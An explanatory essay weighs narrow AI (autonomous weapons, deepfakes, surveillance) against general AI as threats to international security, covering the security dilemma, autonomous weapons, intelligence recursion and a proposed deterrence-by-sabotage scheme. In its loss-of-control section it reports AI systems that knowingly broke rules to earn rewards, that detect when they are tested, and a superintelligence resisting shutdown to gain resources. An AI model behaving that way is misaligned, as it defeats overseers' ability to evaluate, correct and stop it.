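# Narrow AI and general AI as threats to international security: which comes first, and which gets too little attention

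## Narrow AI, general AI and what it means to destabilise a state

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Many AI tools do a single job. An army may use one to spot vehicles in drone video, and a fraudster may use another to copy voices. A few companies are trying to build machines that could do nearly any mental work a person can. People who study war and peace worry about both kinds of AI but disagree about which should worry governments more.

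The disagreement is fairly new. According to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), scholars and diplomats who discussed AI and security long focused almost exclusively on military uses. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, then drew attention to civilian products that others could misuse, and to the chance that very capable systems would sharpen the rivalry between major military powers.

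### Narrow AI, general AI and general-purpose models

Narrow AI performs one specific task, or a few very similar ones. The standard example is a chess program, one of those listed in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can perform, so a narrow system can still be very strong at its own task. A chess program can beat any human player but cannot draft a letter.

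General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks and works with some autonomy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays written for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps imagines one system that could simulate the economic damage from sanctions, trace the effects of a blockade on politics at home and estimate the odds that a proxy war would spread. She contrasts it with narrow AI that identifies targets very well but can do little else. Some writers also speak of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field.

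There is no agreed threshold for general AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring AI with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. By that measure, the systems of late 2025 were less versatile than such an adult overall but far better at some tasks. Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, prefers to argue without the term because people use it to mean so many different things.

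Because the term is vague, two people who disagree about whether general AI is the more urgent danger may be using it for different machines. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has slipped since it left the technical literature. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still called AGI hypothetical. Seven months later, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man offered a definition or a test. Test scores do not settle the matter either, because they can depend heavily on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments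 without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

Much of the difficulty in comparing the two dangers comes from general-purpose models, which can do many more tasks than a chess program but may fall short of general AI. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model that handles text, images and audio, is an example. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which is the finished product. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

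A general-purpose model can become the basis of a tool that does only one thing. A developer first trains the model on a huge and varied collection of text, pictures or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. Someone then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images, which would make the model better at reading scans. Finally, a company builds the model, often one made by another company, into software with a single purpose, such as a customer service chatbot. Intelligence agencies can adapt models in the same way. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas lists the use of large language models in intelligence work among the sources of risk to global security.

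The boundary is also blurred because some tools that seem narrow count as general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues class programs that predict the shapes of biological molecules this way, because researchers can adapt them to other tasks. They also class image generators as general-purpose. A tool that makes fake photographs of politicians can therefore have a narrow use while running on a general-purpose model. It is clearest to call a tool narrow because of the job people give it, whatever model it runs on.

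An improvement in a general-purpose model can therefore improve the narrow tools that run on it, so progress towards general AI also adds to the danger from narrow AI. Makers of narrow tools also don't need a large laboratory of their own, because they can build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) for anyone to download. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warn that users can tamper with them and run them without oversight.

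### What "destabilise" means

Writers on AI and security use "destabilise" in at least three senses. A technology may make war between states more likely. It may make a crisis harder to contain, so that a skirmish or cyberattack escalates, growing in intensity or scope whether or not anyone intends it to. Or it may weaken a state's internal order, for instance by destroying people's trust in elections, courts or the news.

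Authors differ on what counts as destabilising. Puscas is concerned with armed conflict, accidents, escalation and worsening relations between states. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors generally reserve "instability" for conflict between states, and they note that AGI could shake institutions and economies without leading to such conflict. Boulanin and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the pollution of the information citizens rely on and the loss of trust in public debate and political institutions, because they see reliable information and this trust as foundations of lasting peace.

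These senses are worth keeping apart because one kind of instability can occur without the others. Two orderly and popular governments can go to war, and a government can collapse without being invaded. A tool may therefore cause harm in one sense but not in another.

They are also connected, because disorder inside one country can become an international quarrel when a neighbour feels exposed to it. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Austria had strong powers on all sides and feared that revolutions abroad would encourage rebels at home, so its leading statesman, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other states. Britain, an island with stable politics, could take a relaxed view of the same revolutions.

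### The security dilemma and crisis stability

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), still a standard starting point on the subject, gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The problem rarely arises within a state, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours. Between states, no world government exists to enforce promises, so each state has to plan for what the others could do.

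Suppose two rival countries, A and B, don't want each other's land. A buys 100 missiles in case B ever changes its mind. B can see the missiles but can't see why A bought them. Even if B trusts A's present leaders, those leaders cannot bind their successors. So B buys missiles as well. Both countries have spent money to feel safer, and each now faces a more heavily armed rival.

How far this goes depends, in Jervis's account, on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Suppose B can offset every dollar that A spends on attack with 50 cents of defence. A spends $100 million, B answers with $50 million, A adds $25 million, and spending levels off at a total of about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the replies run to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and they keep growing. Where states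 can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, A can protect itself without alarming B, and the dilemma nearly disappears.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation would gain by striking first. For example, A and B might each keep 100 missiles on open ground, where a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. If A strikes first after a border incident, it will face 10 missiles in reply. If it waits, it may lose 90 of its own. B's leaders face the same choice, and A's leaders know it. Both governments may want peace, but both still have a reason to fire. As Jervis puts it, highly vulnerable weapons must be used before they are attacked.

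If both countries now move their missiles into hardened silos and onto submarines, a surprise attack would destroy only 10, and whoever strikes first would face 90 in reply. This second-strike capability, a nuclear state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, removes the reason to hurry. Neither country can defend itself against the other's missiles, but Jervis argues that the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage: both can be secure at once, cheaply, and neither gains by going first.

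Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter as much as the true balance. Before 1914, the powers of continental Europe thought that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after this belief had helped lead them into war.

A could acquire AI software rumoured to find submarines. Whether or not it worked, B's leaders would then doubt their second-strike capability and again have a reason to fire early. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues more generally that even if a disarming AI-enabled strike is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is about to achieve one could prompt an attack. Kreps adds that AI is hard to count. Satellites can photograph missiles, but outsiders cannot easily inspect the datasets, private code and computing clusters behind progress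 in AI, so a cautious state assumes the worst. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, find that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, which makes it very difficult to tell a harmless programme from a threatening one. All of this holds whether the submarine-hunting software is a narrow program or the work of general AI.

### The narrow tools and the question of priority

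Three families of narrow tool figure most in the argument.

Targeting tools search drone video, intercepted calls and other data to pick out people, vehicles or buildings to strike. Some are decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a human to approve. Others are part of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. They include deepfakes, which show a real person or event falsely. Leaders or crowds could believe a fake at a tense moment. Liars could also benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which scholars call the liar's dividend.

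Automated surveillance uses data from cameras, phones and records to identify, track or flag people without a human watching each feed. It may help a government prevent unrest, or it may add to the resentment and fear that lead to it.

Which danger deserves more effort now, the narrow one or the general one? And is the narrow danger underweighted, meaning it gets less attention, money or regulation than its likely harm warrants? Boulanin and colleagues, who drew on the views of more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations, report no clear consensus on which risks are most urgent.

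Some put narrow AI first, arguing that it can destabilise states well before machines match people at all kinds of tasks, and that governments pay this danger too little attention. Others put general AI first, arguing that its dangers are larger and may now be close, though how close is disputed. Still others argue that nobody can rank the two separately, because the same models, companies and rivalries lie behind both.

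## The view that narrow systems are the nearer and neglected danger

The most detailed argument for putting narrow AI first concerns weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. They added that this danger had lately received much less attention than superintelligence.

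Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a danger of autonomous weapons that comes from the absence of the attacker's own soldiers. They set aside the usual objections that a machine may kill civilians or that nobody will answer for its mistakes. In their account, the danger remains even if the weapons obey the basic rules of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, an assumption they acknowledge is optimistic.

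### How a safer war for the attacker could mean more wars

The argument starts with machines replacing soldiers in combat, which had begun by 2024. There were at least 24 models of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it, across 16 countries. The Turkish Kargu-2, which has been used in combat in Libya, can identify individual people by facial recognition. The maker of the American Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside fighter jets, claimed it could produce several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each, less than the price of some missiles. Yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues conceded that few countries had such weapons, and only in limited numbers, so their military significance was still "relatively low". They thought this could change within 5 to 10 years. The rest of the argument therefore depends on a forecast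 that machines will replace soldiers wholesale.

A government that sends soldiers abroad has to answer to the public for those who die. On this view, if machines do the fighting, fewer of its own people die and its leaders lose less support by attacking. This assumes that casualties are a large part of what holds leaders back. Leaders also fear the expense of a war, foreign sanctions and defeat, and machines may do little to reduce those fears.

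Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even with robots fighting, people will probably still have to suffer and die for wars to end. If he is right, the danger that robots make wars politically easier to start may be worse, because leaders could start a war believing they are risking only machines, then find that the enemy will not give in until people die.

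What happens next depends on the opponent. Suppose two rivals of similar strength, A and B, both patrol a disputed sea with uncrewed boats. A sinks one of B's boats to make a point. Nobody has died, so B's leaders feel free to sink two in reply. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect such "low intensity" conflicts to become more likely, and each one could widen into a larger war. They assume that leaders who treat machines as expendable will still fail to keep the exchange limited. But uncrewed boats might instead let B retaliate without killing anyone, and both sides might stop there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not test either possibility against past clashes over drones.

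When an invader faces a much weaker opponent, few of its soldiers die, so its public has little reason to object. The defender loses its main way of making the invasion painful, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues think it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead. Their argument assumes that the prospect of casualties used to deter invaders and that the weaker side can reach targets away from the battlefield. They support it by analogy with the past century, when dominance in other new military technologies sometimes coincided with more small conflicts and terrorism.

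Replacing soldiers with machines could reduce deaths in each war but increase total deaths if wars became more frequent. If a war between soldiers kills 10,000 people and a war between machines kills 4,000, total deaths fall only if wars become less than two and a half times as frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues show that total deaths could rise, but they do not estimate how much more frequent wars would become, so they do not show that the total will rise.

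Better engineering does not help with this problem. More capable weapons can replace more soldiers, so war becomes politically easier as the technology improves, even without superhuman AI. For this reason, the paper's first recommendation is that states should never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. That would make war politically harder again, but governments would have to expose their own troops to avoidable danger.

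The paper also describes a threat to order inside states. A tyrant could use machines that replace soldiers, as could a saboteur who gains control of them. The paper does not explain why, but one reason is that human soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add a danger that arises before any fighting starts. Nobody knows how well the new weapons will work in a real war. Policymakers may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may even look for a conflict in which to test them. Scharre had given a similar warning in a *Foreign Affairs* article that his think tank, CNAS (2019), excerpted. He thought countries had less to fear from falling behind in AI than from a general rush to deploy unsafe systems. In both accounts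 the danger comes from beliefs about a weapon, as in Jervis's account of 1914.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that if an aggressive power built autonomous weapons that nothing else could counter, other states might have to build their own. They call this case hypothetical and far from certain. But a cautious government can rarely rule out that a rival is such a power, and this doubt creates the security dilemma.

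### Fewer forecasts about technology

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say their concern "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" than the fear of superintelligence does. The principle is sound, because a prediction that depends on many uncertain steps is less likely to come true than one that depends on few. If each step independently has a 70% chance of happening, two steps will both happen 49% of the time, but four will all happen only 24% of the time.

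Many narrow AI tools for military use already exist. Of the 26 AI-enabled military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed in 2025, more than half were in use, and the ones in use came from seven countries, including Iran and Estonia. Such tools also do not need scarce hardware. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, runs on a computing module that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. In 2023 the United States set the threshold for its export controls on AI chips 48 times higher than that. Controls that aim to slow the training of giant models would therefore do little to stop the spread of small autonomous drones.

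This advantage covers only the technology. The political-cost argument depends on voters caring a great deal about casualties, leaders responding by fighting more often, and small clashes growing. These steps concern human behaviour rather than machines, but they are also uncertain. Anyone who multiplies probabilities to cast doubt on superintelligence should do the same here.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* extends the argument beyond the battlefield. AI has improved unevenly, passing people in some areas but remaining well behind them in others. If this continues, the first risks to whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology, whatever its other abilities. The essay applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks.

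In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner gives several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and code, but this is much harder for business strategy, where it may take years to see whether a decision was good. Models also do well when people can give them everything relevant as text, and less well when the knowledge is in outdated manuals and colleagues' heads. Toner thinks AI may still surpass people at most things eventually, and she advises paying attention to the order in which abilities arrive.

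One of her reasons complicates the case for military tools. AI is harder to use where somebody is trying to make it fail, as an enemy in war has every incentive to do. Armies may therefore adopt narrow tools more slowly than promoters expect, or adopt them anyway and suffer more failures. In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave the example of a border-patrol robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

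The late Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, noted in a 2024 essay that estimates of when superintelligent machines would arrive ran from a few years to a few decades, but that "the growing risks from today's narrow AI already demand greater attention". Project Syndicate published the essay as *AI and National Security*, and Arab News reprinted it as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. His best example came from Ukraine. Russian forces jam the signals between Ukrainian drones and their operators, so the Ukrainians program the drones to make the final decision to fire. Jamming, an ordinary countermeasure, was enough to make an army give up some human control without any breakthrough in AI.

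The argument that narrow systems are the nearer danger is weaker if general AI is close, and it fails if Huang and Brockman are right that general AI has already arrived.

### Why the danger might escape notice

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that people who discuss AI and national security have fixed on the hypothetical danger that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces have been using AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. These uses already put civilians' lives at risk, and Khlaaf and colleagues think mistakes in them could escalate conflicts.

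Proponents of this view mainly cite a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The thresholds reflected a theory that more computing power brings new and dangerous abilities. But a developer can build a model for a single military task with far less computing, so such a rule misses it. Almost no model of any sort passed the thresholds in 2024.

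Khlaaf and colleagues also object that the debate overlooks personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on personal information collected from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same information can help an army identify and follow someone. Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, such as Lavender, relied on personal data. They were not general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and colleagues see them as a precedent for what armies might do with such models. They describe neglect of a military use that both small specialised programs and large general-purpose models can serve.

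People who think narrow dangers are neglected disagree about which matter most. Nye called biological warfare and terrorism one of the most frightening dangers of AI, and Transformer treats biological risk as the obvious example. Khlaaf and colleagues consider this fear a distraction.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer several explanations for the neglect, and secrecy is the simplest. They say governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether a weapon has fought without human oversight. Officials reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase once implied hands-on remote control, but it can now mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. As machines replace soldiers, fewer people are also on the battlefield to report what happened.

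Dramatic scenarios can also lead people to overlook other risks from AI. Transformer observes that general AI attracts both the investment and the most terrifying predictions. Because nobody agrees on a definition and general AI seems far off, sceptics who dismiss it often dismiss every serious risk from AI as well. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. It argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, and that the familiar story of a machine doing so draws attention away from the ways AI could make human leaders more likely to choose war, such as through miscalculation.

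Researchers may overlook some dangers too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, worry that their colleagues' interest in superintelligence leaves immediate military problems unsolved. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) faults both AI safety researchers and military ethicists for underestimating AI-powered cyberwarfare. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues left cyberwarfare out of their 2024 paper, saying it was complex and needed separate study.

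Finally, states want these weapons. In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues noted that governments may resist regulating alone for fear of losing an advantage. Many of the definitions proposed in international talks make inaction easier because they cover only weapons with "full autonomy". One influential version covers a system only if it expands its abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. A treaty with that wording would leave out most of the weapons that armies use today.

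These are reasons to expect neglect, but they don't measure how much attention the danger gets. According to Nye, diplomats had discussed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without reaching agreement, which suggests that they had noticed the danger but failed to act on it.

### A near risk can still be a small one

A danger can be near without being large. To use invented numbers, suppose narrow weapons add a 1% chance each year of a war that kills a million people, an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. If general AI brings a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion, its expected toll is a million deaths a year, a hundred times higher. A government could then reasonably worry more about the less likely event. Transformer concedes that the harms visible so far, such as lost work for translators and emotional manipulation by a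 chatbot, have not been catastrophic in scale.

One answer is that narrow weapons could start a much larger conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines the argument about political cost with the risk of automated nuclear escalation, which together could threaten humanity's long-term future. In this scenario, nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths, and AI would have helped to start the conflict. This answer depends on small clashes growing into large ones, which is among the least certain steps in the original argument.

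Experts think AI misuse could soon be very destructive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the specialists on average saw a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

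That figure is hard to use in the argument about narrow AI because the category combines autonomous weapons, malware, and biological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack could also pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. Estimates depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

Another answer is that an early danger should be dealt with first, even if it is the smaller one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to decide how much autonomy to allow weapons before fielding them, because reducing it afterwards is much harder. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted also thought early action would help. Their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken. This is a good reason to start work on narrow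 weapons now, but a weaker reason to give them priority over general AI, because the experts expected precautions to help about as much against "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes AI systems acting against human goals. That estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%.

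## The view that general AI should come first

People who put general AI first argue that it could upset the balance of power between major states within months, and that nobody could reverse its worst effects. They can accept that narrow AI weapons are already in use and that general AI is harder to predict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for this view at length and proposes that governments treat advanced AI much as they have treated nuclear weapons.

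### How a small lead could become a large one

General AI could do the work of the engineers who design missiles, submarine detectors and computer viruses, so it could improve every part of a military at once, whereas a better missile improves only one. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation.

The process would start with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that matches the best human researchers, works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. The copies design a better system, which then designs a better one, in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Experiments use scarce computing power, so progress would probably not speed up a millionfold, but even a tenfold gain would fit a decade of progress into a year.

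At that pace, a short head start matters a great deal. If country A begins its recursion six months before country B, A will have made five years' worth of progress by the time B begins. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the prediction that A would then win outright. A's AI would invent new weapons and automate whole industries, until A could neutralise its opponents with little harm to itself.

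Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for a lesser kind of superiority, in which A might be able to shut down B's power grid or overwhelm its army with new drones, but B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A would have what they call a strategic monopoly only if B could no longer retaliate, for example because A's AI had found B's submarines and mobile launchers.

A's lead might not last long enough for any of this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out such leads. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most skilled state hackers.

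Being first may also matter less than using the technology well. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, points out that in past military revolutions the countries that adopted an invention well gained more than the inventors. He still takes the danger of a sudden breakthrough seriously, and asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. The model might find so many holes in a rival's networks that the rival could no longer retaliate in cyberspace.

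This "wonder weapon" is the first of Mitre's five problems. The second is a broader shift of power towards states that adopt general AI well. The third is that general AI could teach amateurs to build dangerous weapons, and the fourth is that it might act independently of its makers. The fifth is that the race itself could cause conflict, whether or not anybody wins it.

### Why a rival might attack first

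B's government can see that A is building an AI system but cannot be sure what it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that B is in danger along with everyone else if A loses control of the system, and may be at A's mercy if A keeps control. B therefore has a motive to stop the project before it succeeds, even if A has no plans to attack anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues point to earlier cases in which fear of a rising rival made people contemplate extreme measures. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States attacked neither country.

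Brundage thinks governments may have less time to respond sensibly to AI than they had during the Cold War, when they had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways to talk to each other. He argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a leader might believe that the chance to act was about to disappear.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligent machine may dismiss the idea as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme. The two countries at the forefront of AI, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, so either would be risking annihilation to stop research that looked harmless. Even so, they think a government might take that risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They cite the Cuban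 missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. A race could also worsen the existing quarrel over Taiwan, which China claims and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### A proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each major power warn the others that it will disable any AI project that aims at dominance or risks a loss of control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to strike. A government that expected its project to be disabled would have little reason to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are hard to protect.

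The sabotage would go in stages. Spies would first read the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack the cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

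Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this arrangement would need maintenance. They say rivals should agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. Rivals should also build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The standoff is meant to give rivals time to reach such agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades.

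The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a saboteur has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a project is dangerous, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The victim may not know what happened either. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that training runs are unpredictable, because this gives hackers cover. But a government whose training run fails through an ordinary bug may then blame its rival. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, in which case the threat would depend on missiles.

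Brundage would also threaten force in extreme cases, but only to enforce safety standards that states had already agreed on, and only after milder penalties such as cutting off chip supplies. Without agreed standards, a sabotage campaign is hard to distinguish from the preventive attack it is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Those who put general AI first most fear a permanent monopoly of power and a loss of control. Amadori and colleagues explain that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner can control its AI, while those who expect human extinction assume it cannot. The same AI could not easily fulfil both predictions. But the argument for putting general AI first does not depend on which is right, as long as one of them is likely enough and neither outcome can be reversed.

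A monopoly could be permanent because the winner could stop anyone else from building a rival system. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI-driven surveillance would then keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues note that an American victory would not remove this danger, since the technology could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

Loss of control is a less familiar idea. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training, so the system may act differently once people put it to use. They cite recent systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward, and others that can often tell when they are being tested. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with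 more resources and without being switched off. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose nest lies where somebody wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* cites a survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about a machine nobody had built, so they are weak evidence of the true probability, but they show that the worry is common among people who work on AI.

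Engineers normally make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would not work for the later stages of an intelligence recursion, because a single failure might leave no chance to fix it. They recall that scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. In a race to superintelligence, they think, officials might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, rather than fall behind.

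### Why competition makes mistakes more likely

Brundage argues that companies were already cutting corners in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies stating that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that testing had become more efficient, but he says that if this were the whole explanation, companies would also have fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much.

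An overly flattering chatbot does limited damage. Brundage worried that the same habits would continue as models became more powerful, which he expected to happen quickly. He forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Developers could then no longer argue that a model was safe because it was not clever enough to do much harm.

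Rendall and colleagues expect a race between governments to shorten the time available for safety research, reduce its funding and make the United States and China less willing to cooperate on it. A race also gives the least careful developer the most influence. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and launching it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will do so.

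Some people draw the opposite conclusion. In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to gain a comfortable lead, then use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack before the United States had won and that the American government would choose to slow down once it was ahead.

### Starting before general AI arrives

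According to Aspen Strategy Group, the laws and institutions needed to stop one person, company or government from abusing superintelligence could take years to develop and negotiate. Countries would not trust a treaty without a way to check that others were obeying it. The nuclear treaties depended on such methods, but no reliable one existed for AI when the group's paper came out. A government that waited for general AI before starting this work would probably finish too late. Mitre likewise urges the US government to plan now for a loss of control or a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

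People who put narrow AI first also want early action, since armies rarely give up weapons they have come to rely on. Those who put general AI first can answer that people are still able to respond to the harms narrow AI causes. After a deepfake distorts an election or a targeting error kills a family, courts can still punish those responsible, armies can withdraw faulty software and news organisations can learn to check suspicious footage. The Aspen Strategy Group accepts that deepfakes are already used in political campaigns, but warns that later advances in AI could do democracy far more harm.

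This is a good answer for most individual errors, though it does little for the people they kill. It also assumes that institutions will adapt, when more than a decade of talks have failed to produce even a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It does not address the fear that narrow AI weapons could help start a nuclear war, which would be as hard to undo as anything general AI might do.

Supporters of this view also argue that general AI is the neglected danger. Rendall and colleagues say that international relations scholars have focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI.

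### Would general AI end nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the idea that general AI would let one state dominate the rest. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon argues that a country made far richer and better armed by general AI would face the same problem with a nuclear-armed enemy, unless it could destroy all of that enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a near-perfect defence against them.

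A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. With a 99.9% chance for each target, it rises to 82%, which leaves nearly a one in five chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker cannot rehearse the operation against a real enemy, so it has no good way to learn whether its true figure is 99% or 99.9%. General AI could improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their predictions were right.

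The defender has many countermeasures, most of which do not require general AI. It can build decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, it could put submarines in a large lake. If the attacker's missile defences improved, the defender would have more reason to use other routes, such as smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country ahead of time, much as smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs past border guards. Fearon acknowledges that such measures would have drawbacks and create new dangers. States that hid nuclear bombs in one another's cities might still deter each other, but few people would consider that arrangement stable.

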